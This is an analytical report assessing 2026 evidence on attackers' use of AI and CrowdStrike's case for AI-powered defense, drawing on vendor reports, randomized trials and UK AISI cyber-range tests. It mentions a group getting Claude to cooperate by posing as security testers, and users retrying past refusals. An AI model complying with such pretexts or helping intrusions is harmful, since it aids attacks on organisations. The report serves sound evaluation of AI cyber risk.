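Anthropic reports that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues based each account's risk score on the user's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm.

The label "medium or higher" makes the ratings sound more severe than they were. According to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, under 1% of users in Verizon's overlapping sample were rated high or critical, which would be at most seven people. If the 832 accounts were similar, almost all of the increase came from accounts moving from low to medium.

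Guru and colleagues also write that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing, but they base this on the change in the share of accounts that are medium risk or higher. That share can rise without any increase in the number of dangerous users. Suppose the first half contains 200 accounts, 67 of them medium risk or higher. Suppose the second half contains the same 67 but only 52 low-risk accounts, because Anthropic now bans beginners before they leave enough detail to study. The share would then rise from about 33% to 56%.

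The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They still believe that behavior changed, because users asked for less help with phishing and building malware and more with work inside a network, such as listing its accounts. That is reasonable evidence that what the banned users wanted changed, but it doesn't show how many organizations they got into, because much of the score depends on the conversation and on potential harm.

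### Google's two vantage points

Google can sometimes connect a prompt with a victim because it runs Gemini, owns Mandiant and tracks attackers' campaigns. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 update, which covers the last quarter of 2025, describes an unidentified attacker who used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the attacker send phishing emails to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defense sector.

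A Chinese group used Gemini and other tools to research people in Pakistan, and soon included similar targets in a campaign. The link between the research and the campaign is weaker here, because Google didn't see the group go after the people it had researched. A group with a long-standing interest in Pakistan might have chosen such targets anyway.

State-backed groups mainly used Google's Gemini for coding, research on targets and known vulnerabilities, and help after a break-in. Google had not seen them gain "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". A tool on the criminal market advertised autonomous agents, but Google had not seen anyone use them.

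Google Threat Intelligence Group's tone was very different nine months later. It titled its November 2026 update *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, and an accompanying statement said that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes the main case, a system called exploit_agent that researchers found on an exposed server. It read software updates to work out which flaws they fixed, then tried to attack computers that hadn't installed them. The server also held data stolen from victims.

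Google didn't disclose how many organizations the system had broken into. Two other cases also lack a count of successful break-ins. In one, attackers used a framework called CAIRN in intrusions that affected the US aerospace sector, among others. In the other, attackers used a tool based on PentAGI to scan organizations across Asia.

John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale. Some of the AI-generated exploits did not work.

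CrowdStrike's reporting on AI agents changed in the same way as Google's. In February 2026, CrowdStrike wrote that attackers had evidently not adopted agents at scale, but by September it was tracking about 26 groups that used them. The two companies have different customers and reported the same shift within the same few months, which makes it more credible than either report would alone, though neither has published enough to measure it.

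The November update includes cost figures for LLMjacking, which CrowdStrike described without any. Matthews reports that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and that the worst cases reached $1 million in total.

### If every attacker uses AI

Commenting on Google's previous update, Hultquist said "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). According to CyberInsider, that update drew on Mandiant's investigations, Google's tracking of attackers, and detections on Google's own platforms. Hultquist was making an assumption based on such evidence, so his remark doesn't mean that Google caught every group using a model.

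If it is right, CrowdStrike's category of "AI-enabled adversaries" would now include all adversaries, and the growth in their attacks would be the growth in all attacks, which CrowdStrike put at about 4% for the year to June 2026.

If the groups missing from CrowdStrike's list were also using AI in 2025, comparing them with the listed groups would show little about AI's effect.

### Can any of this confirm the 89%?

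None of these companies has published a figure that could confirm or refute the 89% rise. A direct test would need the number of attacks by AI-using groups in both 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's analysis starts in March 2025, so it has no 2024 figure, and neither does Verizon's sample of Claude users. Mandiant reports shares of its cases but not the number of cases. Palo Alto Networks' evidence on AI is about speed, and Google describes examples.

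Mandiant's data offer a partial check on two of the groups in CrowdStrike's AI chart. According to Kutscher, the cluster that includes most North Korean remote workers was among those Mandiant encountered most often in the Americas. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) ranks Akira, the ransomware that PUNK SPIDER uses, as the second most common malware family of the year. Both groups were evidently busy in 2025, whatever part AI played.

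CrowdStrike's chart shows incidents involving FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, a North Korean group, rising 109%, but that growth is hard to check against Mandiant's data. There, insiders rose from 5% to 6% of cases where the way in was known, and most of the insiders in both years were North Korean workers. Because "most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all, the North Koreans' share could have more than doubled, from about 2.5% to nearly 6%, or fallen from nearly 5% to about 3%.

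Attacks could also rise 89% without any rise in breaches. If attackers make 1,000 attempts one year and 1,890 the next, and 50 succeed each year, a company that counts attempts reports 89% growth, while one that counts breaches reports none. CrowdStrike's software can detect an intruder before any serious damage, whereas Verizon counts confirmed breaches and Palo Alto Networks counts major incidents. If AI mainly helps attackers try more often, Verizon's and Palo Alto Networks' numbers should grow more slowly than CrowdStrike's.

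Crime statistics wouldn't confirm or refute the 89% rise either. The FBI's yearly internet crime figures, for example, count complaints from victims, who seldom know which group attacked them or what software it used.

The sources agree that attackers are using AI more, mostly for ordinary work such as coding, research and writing. But Verizon's figures on AI use come from Anthropic, and Google's tracker draws on Mandiant's cases, so the five companies besides CrowdStrike provide only about three separate bodies of evidence. All five also sell security services or AI models.

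Google could come closest to an independent test. It knows which groups it has caught using Gemini, and its Mandiant unit has investigated break-ins by some of them. If Google published yearly counts of break-ins by those groups and by groups it hadn't caught, outsiders could see whether the gap between the two resembles the one CrowdStrike reports. The comparison would still miss groups that use only other companies' models.

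## Whether AI makes attackers faster or more capable

Attackers use AI more than they used to, but people disagree about what they gain from it. AI makes attackers faster if they can carry out the same attack in less time, or more attacks in the same time. For example, a gang might get a script from a chatbot in a minute when its programmer would have needed an hour to write it. AI makes attackers more capable if they succeed at something they couldn't do before, such as when a gang with no programmer gets a script it would otherwise have done without.

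Speed and capability are hard to separate when a defense works only because attackers are slow. Suppose a company needs 40 minutes to notice an intruder and disconnect the first machine. An attacker who needs 48 minutes to reach a second machine would fail, but could succeed with the same skills by cutting that time to 29 minutes. Making more attempts can have the same effect. A caller who fools one help desk in 200 has a 22% chance of getting a password after 50 calls, and a 99% chance after 1,000.

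It also matters who the ability is new to. A beginner who breaks into a server with a well-known exploit has gained a new ability, but defenders have seen the attack before.

### CrowdStrike's position in February

CrowdStrike wrote in its February report that AI mainly improves established methods and doesn't create new kinds of attack. It reached the same conclusion about LAMEHUG, the malware that uses a language model to generate commands.

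On the same page of the report, CrowdStrike says that AI lets attackers adopt techniques "beyond their existing areas of expertise", which is a claim about capability. The best example is FRANTIC TIGER, an Indian group that likely used AI to help build malware with uncommon file formats it had little experience with. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the malware worked, or whether the group could have learned the formats without AI.

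CrowdStrike thinks moderately resourced groups benefit most from AI, but it writes that less sophisticated attackers also use it to attempt things they otherwise wouldn't understand well enough to try. These attackers often make mistakes because they can't recognize errors in the model's output. FunkLocker, the ransomware with flawed encryption, may be an example.

The foreword, signed by George Kurtz, says AI "elevated less sophisticated threat actors and amplified the most advanced ones". It leaves out the group in between, which the AI chapter identifies as the main beneficiary. "Elevated" is defensible if it means beginners now attempt harder attacks, but most readers will take it to mean they succeed at them.

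CrowdStrike expected its assessment to change. It wrote that people still had to check AI output for invented facts and other errors, but that such limits would likely become less common. It also thought sophisticated groups were highly likely to keep working toward autonomous attacks.

### Reactions to the report

The February coverage did little to test these claims. Infosecurity Magazine, CyberScoop and Cyber Daily's *CrowdStrike says cyber criminals are rapidly adopting AI for cyber crime* (2026) mostly restated the report and quoted nobody outside CrowdStrike. Infosecurity Magazine repeated the finding that attackers use AI to improve existing methods. Cyber Daily repeated the "elevated" sentence without the chapter's warning about errors. It also wrote that PUNK SPIDER had increased its use of AI by 134%, but that figure is the rise in the group's intrusions.

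Independent experts have addressed the wider question, though not in reply to the report. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes a skeptical, peer-reviewed study prepared for a workshop in June 2026. The researchers found that criminals were experimenting with AI but, as far as they could tell, getting no real benefit in their own work. They told industry not to panic yet, and saw more danger in companies' own poorly secured AI agents and insecure AI-written software. The study predates the agentic attacks of the following summer and autumn.

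The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is much more worried but agrees that the methods are old. Martin reported on November 3 in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Horne said attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws far more widely, but AI hasn't "invented new ways to attack us". In its annual review, the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

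The rise in attacks seems to have come late in the year. In September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By November 24, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency blamed widely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. It added that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave no capability beyond what a typical attacker could get.

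The attacks that the NCSC described used known weaknesses, which is some evidence against a forecast by CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers. In February, he told CyberScoop to expect, within three to nine months, an explosion of attackers using AI to find and exploit zero-days. The nine months ended on the day of the NCSC's statement. Some AI-assisted zero-day attacks have occurred, including one that the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure reported in September, and others may still be undetected.

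### People hacking with and without AI

Unlike case reports, a randomized trial can compare how people perform with and without AI. RAND, an American research institute, ran one for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

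AI made little measurable difference to whether people could complete a whole attack. On the easiest of three attack chains, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences were generally not statistically significant, but AI may still have had an effect. If the trial had 40 novices in each group, a gap would have had to be about 20 points to be significant.

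The speed results point the same way and are just as uncertain. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. The true time saving could be larger, because AI may have helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have given up, and their long times would raise the AI group's average.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain, which fits CrowdStrike's description of weak attackers who start more than they can finish. The models' safeguards also slowed down about one AI user in five. Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

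A newer experiment used an agent instead of a chatbot and found larger gains. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grouped 40 people into pairs with similar penetration testing experience. One randomly chosen person in each pair could use Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical copies of a network.

The people with AI found more valid weaknesses, on more machines, than those without it. More of them got results on the internal machines, which outsiders can't reach directly. But the highest individual score went to somebody without AI.

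Getting into the internal network looks like a gain in capability, but because the study had an eight-hour limit, AI may only have saved time. Someone without AI who failed to get in within eight hours might have succeeded in twenty. To tell the difference, Yu and colleagues would have had to let the group without AI continue until its members succeeded or gave up.

The participants still directed much of the agent's work. Yu and colleagues recorded 1,131 human interventions, about one every eight or nine minutes for each participant using AI. When they ran the same agent once on its own, it didn't get into any internal machines, although one run is weak evidence.

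People with AI tested off-limits machines much more often than people without it. Criminals ignore such limits anyway, but the extra activity gives defenders more to notice. People who used the same model also tended to follow similar attack paths, so defenders may see the same approaches from unrelated attackers.

### Do beginners or experts gain more?

In the RAND trial, AI seemed to help novices more, while CrowdStrike thinks groups in the middle benefit most. Hacking contests haven't settled the question. Hack The Box, a company that runs security training and contests, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams over three days and 36 challenges. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot but less-skilled teams got weaker results. That is hard to reconcile with a chart from the same contest in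 Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, whose caption says that AI's advantage narrows as human expertise increases. The teams also presumably chose whether to use AI, which makes the contest weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

CrowdStrike's point that recognizing errors takes expertise has better support. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied people working with AI at an in-person contest. The models produced flawed reasoning, made-up facts and code that didn't work. Participants trusted them less as a result, especially those who knew the most about such contests. Experts may have been better at spotting the errors, or they may have given the models harder tasks.

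An attacker can also succeed with AI without getting any better at hacking. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analyzed six years of data from Carnegie Mellon's student security competitions and concluded that people can now get the right answer without building the skill. In 2026 the median time to solve a first hard challenge was five minutes. A criminal who relies on a model in this way is more capable only while they have access to it, which an AI company could end by closing the account.

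### Agents without a skilled operator

RAND's result was out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used plain requests that drew on no real security knowledge, and intervened only when a process hung. People with chatbots had almost never completed the harder challenges, even with eight hours.

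That is clearly a gain in capability for a beginner, but the follow-up doesn't show whether the newer models or the switch from a chatbot to an agent mattered more. The researchers also operated the agent themselves, so nobody has tested whether a real novice would do as well. In at least one case, a model built on progress that a different model had left on the target, so its task was easier than the human participants'.

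The agent that failed on its own in Yu and colleagues' experiment used a different model, against a different kind of target, from those in RAND's tests. Each RAND challenge had a defined goal. In an open-ended network, the attacker has to decide what is worth pursuing, and a weaker model may fail at that decision.

The software around the model already made a large difference on a real network in 2025. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested ten professionals and several agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own multi-agent system, ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and did better than nine of the ten professionals, while existing agents did worse than most of them. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional tester, though it raised more false alarms and struggled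 with graphical programs. Such a system would mainly bring speed and lower costs to an organization that already employs good hackers, but it would give an organization without them abilities it didn't have.

### The UK's simulated networks

AISI tests what models can do without human help by letting them attack simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI found that it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

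AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many practices that security experts recommend, and nobody planted a way in.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both of these OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The results, with the times and costs that Constantin gives, were:

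| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which couldn't do the task at all. GPT-6.2 Astra is only faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. The newest model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 78%, but this doesn't prove that it always succeeds.

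The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which AISI had seen in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

AISI said the results support OpenAI's judgment that both models reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model reaches this threshold if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new attack strategies against well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Either ability would go well beyond the improvements to established methods that CrowdStrike described in February.

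Another outside test found large gains but also a limit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14%, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". (The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels may be a poor guide to what is difficult for an AI.)

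### What Zero Energy leaves out

Three conditions made the Zero Energy test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the models refuse harmful requests. No security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that an error in the setup also let the models start with extra access. The result therefore doesn't show that anybody with the public version can break into a real company.

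The lack of a security team could matter most, because noisy activity in a real network can get an attacker thrown out. Even the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, over four times the 71 minutes that CrowdStrike's 1-10-60 rule allows defenders to respond to an intrusion. AISI has acknowledged that its earlier ranges had no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts.

But many real victims don't respond nearly that fast. The median intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days, about 22 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15 hours. An agent might be easier to detect than those intruders, but a company that takes two weeks to notice a person could well miss an agent until its run is over.

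It's less clear how much the setup error helped. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and still failed, the error can't explain the whole result, though it may have let the newer models skip their hardest step. Repeating the test without the error would show how much it mattered.

With the safeguards switched off, AISI's tests measure what a model could do for somebody who got around them or had an equally strong model without any, but not how often attackers get around safeguards. Refusals in the RAND trial slowed people down but usually didn't stop them from trying again, and the Chinese group that Anthropic caught in 2025 got Claude to cooperate by claiming to do security testing.

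These tests also have no human comparison group. A skilled human team might have broken into Zero Energy too, perhaps in less time. The results are therefore much better evidence of how a model could help a beginner than of how it could help an expert.

### Whether the February verdict still holds

CrowdStrike's claim that AI mostly improves established methods still described real attacks fairly well in early December. The NCSC said much the same in November, and Meyers said in October that the four groups that had left their servers open used no new exploits. But AI can now carry out more of an attack, as the year's agentic intrusions show.

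The verdict is out of date as a description of what AI can do. GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in real products and work out a route into a network where nobody planted one. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on December 1 in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a week after its statement about familiar weaknesses. The earlier statement was about attacks that had already happened, while the response was about the abilities of the newest models.

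Real attackers usually use less advanced models than those. The four groups almost always used older ones, so their agents may have been more like the agent that stalled in Yu and colleagues' experiment than like GPT-6.2 Astra.

CrowdStrike's view of who benefits from AI has held up less well. In February, beginners had to know enough to notice when a model was wrong. An agent that runs its own commands detects many of the errors itself and can try again. It still won't catch every mistake. For example, the apparent AI agent never saved its encryption key.

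### The October warning

On October 21, CrowdStrike warned that low-skilled hackers would likely become much more dangerous over the next 12 months, according to Geller. In February, the foreword had described a similar change as something that had already happened.

The warning has better support than the foreword did. Two of the four groups succeeded with simple harnesses, and RAND's follow-up shows that a publicly available agent can supply much of the missing skill. But a simple harness doesn't prove that its user was unskilled, because an expert may also prefer a free tool that works.

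"Much more dangerous" is also hard to check. A fair test would need a measure chosen in advance, such as how many organizations are breached by attackers with no earlier record of successful intrusions. CrowdStrike would also have to judge attackers' skill by something other than the quality of the attack, because a good AI agent can make a beginner's work look professional.

Whether AI makes attackers more capable depends largely on when strong models become available without safeguards. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, open models lagged the best models by six to ten months, and the gap has since narrowed. With the 2025 lag, an open model as good as the GPT-6.2 Astra that AISI tested in November 2026 would arrive between May and September 2027, within CrowdStrike's 12 months. AISI cautions that its findings don't predict whether open models will match the recent jumps, which began with Mythos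 Preview and GPT-5.5.

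## CrowdStrike's case for AI-powered defense

In the foreword to CrowdStrike's February report, George Kurtz writes that defending against attackers who use AI "requires operating at machine speed", and that the company's mission of stopping breaches "requires a single platform". Together with the rest of the report, this makes an argument in four steps:

1. Attackers move in minutes.
2. People alone can't investigate that fast.
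3. Detection and response must therefore be automated with AI.
4. This works best on one platform that sees every system.

CrowdStrike has good evidence that some attackers are fast and that people need software to keep up with them, but much less evidence that the software has to be AI or come from one company.

### How fast defenders need to be

The 29-minute average breakout time supports the claim that many criminals move in minutes. By September, the company's message had become more extreme. *AI-based cyberattacks reshape cybersecurity* (Veiga, 2026) quotes the analyst Dave Vellante's summary of Kurtz's conference speech: "There is no breakout time." Vellante compared this with figures of two minutes, 72 seconds and 30 seconds from earlier years, which are close to CrowdStrike's fastest recorded times, not its averages.

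If breakout took no time, a faster response could no longer confine an attack to one machine, so instant breakout is a poor argument for buying faster detection. Defenders would have to rely more on keeping attackers out and limiting what each account can reach.

Some intruders are also much slower. The Russian group COZY BEAR persuaded someone at an American non-profit to hand over a login code, then tried to register its own device. The attempt likely failed because the organization allowed devices to enroll only from its own network. According to CrowdStrike, the group spent hours over three days trying to get around this rule. The group still set up a lasting login, so the rule wasn't a complete defense, but it gave the defenders more time without any AI.

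CrowdStrike's August report gives another reason to install updates quickly. Among flaws with public attack code, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike saw in the first half of 2026 happened within 48 hours of the code's release. Because the figure counts exploitation rather than flaws, a few frequently attacked flaws could account for most of it. Some of the exploitation may also have been harmless. After one Linux flaw became public, CrowdStrike linked about 94% of the first day's related events to testing. Still, monthly updates are clearly too slow for some flaws.

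### What has to be automated

OverWatch, CrowdStrike's threat hunting team, gets 14 million leads a day. If a person needed one minute to check each lead, the team would need about 29,000 people working eight-hour shifts. CrowdStrike reasonably calls manual review at this scale unfeasible.

But sorting events by hand was unfeasible before ChatGPT too. CrowdStrike was already collecting trillions of them a week in early 2020, and it must have relied on software to sort them. Fixed rules and older statistical methods can do much of this work. CrowdStrike calls the whole system "AI" without saying how much of the sorting depends on language models or agents, so the volume of data is an argument for automation in general.

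A fast response doesn't always need AI. The firewall that blocked CHATTY SPIDER's first upload only had to apply a rule. AI is more useful when the activity could be legitimate, such as when an administrator logs in at night from a new city. A model can look up the account's history, check what else happened on the machine and summarize the evidence for an analyst.

If AI cut the ten-minute investigation in CrowdStrike's 1-10-60 rule to one minute, the total response time would only fall from 71 minutes to 62, which is still more than twice the average breakout time of 29 minutes. To contain an attack within that time, defenders have to disconnect the affected machine before the full cleanup. Software can do that in seconds if it has permission, so the harder question is when to let it act without waiting for a person.

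CrowdStrike keeps people in charge of its threat hunting. The August report says OverWatch uses AI to find and rank activity, with human-led expertise "always the final determinant". OverWatch then warns the customer and explains how to contain the threat. Fast analysis makes little difference if nobody at the customer reads the warning for an hour. CrowdStrike also sells a managed service that responds on customers' behalf.

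### One platform or several

The case for monitoring every system at once is strong. A team that watched only employees' computers would have missed most of the SCATTERED SPIDER intrusion, which ran mainly through cloud accounts and virtual servers.

But a company can keep its records in one place without getting them all from one vendor. Many companies use a SIEM, a system that collects and searches records from different security products. The report itself recommends consolidating telemetry and connecting events across systems, and OverWatch hunts in data from other vendors' products.

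When a customer buys everything from one company, the records fit together without extra work, and the same software can investigate an alert and disconnect the machine. But one mistake or blind spot can affect everything. VAPOR PANDA's operators told their agents to look for machines without CrowdStrike's sensor, and a second company's product might have been monitoring those machines.

CrowdStrike's marketing goes further than its recommendations. On September 2, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that "only CrowdStrike can investigate every domain simultaneously", and included the network among those domains. Less than twelve weeks later, according to 24/7 Wall St., Kurtz said that buying the network security company Zscaler would "add the network". Both statements can be true if CrowdStrike was analyzing network data from other companies' products in September. In that case, a customer can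 get the benefit without buying everything from CrowdStrike.

### The seven recommendations

The report ends with seven recommendations, and most of what they ask for doesn't require AI:

| Recommendation | Measures that work without AI | Where AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the company's AI systems | Access limits, data classification, checks on suppliers | Spotting malicious prompts |
| Protect identities and cloud applications | Phishing-resistant login, least privilege | Spotting unusual account activity |
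| Close gaps between security tools | Collecting records in one place | Connecting events across systems |
| Secure the software supply chain | Code signing, checks on dependencies | Finding suspicious code in packages |
| Patch and monitor edge devices | Fast patching, logging, dividing the network into segments | Choosing which flaws to fix first |
| Hunt for intruders using threat intelligence | Learning which groups attack similar companies | Agents that help analysts |
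| Prepare people for attacks | Training, rehearsals | Little need for it |

The right-hand column is mostly an assessment of where AI might be useful, since only the recommendation on threat hunting explicitly calls for AI in defense. CrowdStrike softened that recommendation during the year, even as its warnings about AI attacks grew stronger. In February, it wrote that organizations "must augment analysts with specialized AI agents". In August, it wrote that such agents "can further accelerate" the work.

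Defenses that don't use AI, such as phishing-resistant login, can be very effective. Some phishing kits sit between the victim and the real login page and pass on everything the victim types, including one-time codes. A security key defeats these kits because it checks the website's address and won't work on a fake page. It doesn't stop device code phishing, in which the victim enters a code from the attacker on the genuine login page and so approves the attacker's session. CrowdStrike reports that monthly attempts at device code phishing rose fifteenfold in six months. Companies that don't need device code login can turn it off.

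Least privilege means giving each account only the access it needs. CHATTY SPIDER steals the data it can reach from the first machine it compromises, so a law firm that restricts access to its shared folders loses less, even when the group works quickly.

In an even clearer example from the August report, OVERCAST PANDA, a Chinese group, installed spyware on laptops that business travelers had apparently left in their hotel rooms in China. The attackers started the laptops from a USB device, which bypassed the operating system and its security software. CrowdStrike recommends encrypting the disk, requiring a password before startup and never leaving a laptop unattended. OverWatch was still important because it recognized the spyware's behavior once the laptops were running normally again.

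AI could make some of the other measures more practical. According to Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026), CrowdStrike counted 7,400 newly published software flaws in June 2026, about 250 a day and almost twice as many as a year earlier. A company might need AI to decide which of those flaws affect it and which to fix first, though it doesn't need AI to install the updates.

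### Leads triggered by AI agents

CrowdStrike reports that AI agents produced 2.5 times as many leads as people did, but this figure is not evidence that AI defense works. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) described it as a comparison of "AI-generated" and "human-generated" leads and cited it as a sign of AI's growing role in threat hunting.

These agents run on customers' systems, and when one does something suspicious, it triggers a lead for the hunters to check. CrowdStrike writes that the increase makes it harder to tell malicious activity from expected AI behavior. The figure therefore measures how much work AI creates for defenders and doesn't show how much of their work AI does.

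The August report seems to compare the number of leads from agents and from people, while CrowdStrike's press release compares the growth in those numbers. The company's blog post says agents surface "2.5x more" leads, which literally means 3.5 times as many. Expert Insights dates the figure to the first quarter of 2026 and treats it as a comparison of the numbers themselves, which is the most natural reading. If agents trigger 2.5 times as many leads as people, and every lead comes from one or the other, agents trigger about 71% of them.

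Even then, agents may not be riskier than people. Expert Insights calls them the leading source of "risky behavior", but a coding agent can run hundreds of commands while its user runs a few. If agents run ten times as many commands as people and trigger 2.5 times as many leads, each agent command is a quarter as likely as a person's to look suspicious.

The figure does support the claim that people need help with the volume of leads. CrowdStrike could make it more informative by also publishing the share of agent-triggered leads that ended in a customer warning. If nearly all of these leads came from employees' coding assistants, companies could reduce the volume by giving agents their own accounts and restricting what they can run.

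### Evidence that AI defense works

CrowdStrike supports its case for AI-powered defense with case studies, counts of its output and its own evaluations. For example, it says that OverWatch's findings led to more than 1 million new detections and potential preventions in a year. That count measures the system's output, but not how many of the additions caught real attacks or flagged something harmless.

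In September, the company introduced SafeMind, a family of AI models it built with Nvidia for defenders. Futurum Group's *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution* notes that the cost and detection figures came from CrowdStrike's own evaluations. The figures may be accurate, but a company can choose which tests to run and which results to publish.

None of this evidence comes from an independent trial that measured error rates. The experiments by RAND and by Yu and colleagues tested attackers who had AI, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested its hardest network with nobody defending it. A comparable trial for defenders would randomly assign the same mixture of real attacks and harmless activity to analysts with and without AI. It would record how long they took, how many attacks they missed and how often they raised false alarms.

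The false alarm rate matters because real attacks are rare. OverWatch sends about 100 notifications a day from 14 million leads. Suppose an AI system catches every real attack but wrongly flags one harmless lead in 1,000. It would raise about 14,000 false alarms a day, so more than 99% of its alarms would be wrong. For even half of them to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one lead in 140,000. These figures are rough because several leads can belong to one intrusion, but a system with "99.9% accuracy" could still be useless without further checks.

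An analyst who reviews the alarms can catch these mistakes, though the review slows the process somewhat. An attacker can also deliberately cause the system to make mistakes. An agent that investigates an intrusion has to read files, emails and commands that the intruder may have written, so it needs some of the same protection against prompt injection that CrowdStrike recommends for other AI systems.

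### The outage of July 2024

A defensive product can do serious damage by accident, as CrowdStrike's did on July 19, 2024, when the company sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its sensor. The file made the sensor try to read a 21st input value when the program had supplied only 20. Because the sensor runs in the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

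The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million computers. The crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Many machines couldn't stay running long enough to receive a fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

The outage shows what can happen when software has deep access to millions of computers and acts on all of them at once. CrowdStrike's automated check had approved the file, and the company then skipped a gradual rollout because it used this type of update to respond quickly to new threats. No AI agent made a bad decision that day, so the outage isn't evidence that AI makes more mistakes than people.

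Afterwards, CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages so that a fault would affect a small group first, but some customers therefore wait longer for protection. Automated response involves the same trade-off, and the right balance depends on what the software is about to do.

Suppose disconnecting a machine in time prevents a $1 million loss. If a mistaken disconnection costs $500, as it might for an employee's laptop, disconnecting is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above about 0.05%. If a mistake costs $200,000, as it might for a hospital's main server, the chance must be above about 17%. A company could therefore let AI disconnect a few laptops but require a person's approval for servers, or for more than a handful of machines in an hour. The hourly limit would also reduce the damage if the system went wrong everywhere at once.

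### What CrowdStrike stands to gain

CrowdStrike reported its latest results on November 23, 2026, for the quarter that ended on October 31. Revenue rose 28% to $1.58 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. Annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, reached $6.26 billion. The company added $419 million of that during the quarter, up from $265 million in the same quarter a year earlier (CrowdStrike, 2025).

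Products for securing AI still account for a small part of CrowdStrike's recurring revenue. After the quarter ended, Kurtz said, Falcon Guardian, which monitors and restricts companies' AI agents, passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue "in its first year". That is equivalent to about 1.6% of the company's total. CrowdStrike introduced the Guardian name only in September, so the first year presumably includes sales of Falcon AIDR, the earlier product that Guardian appears to be based on.

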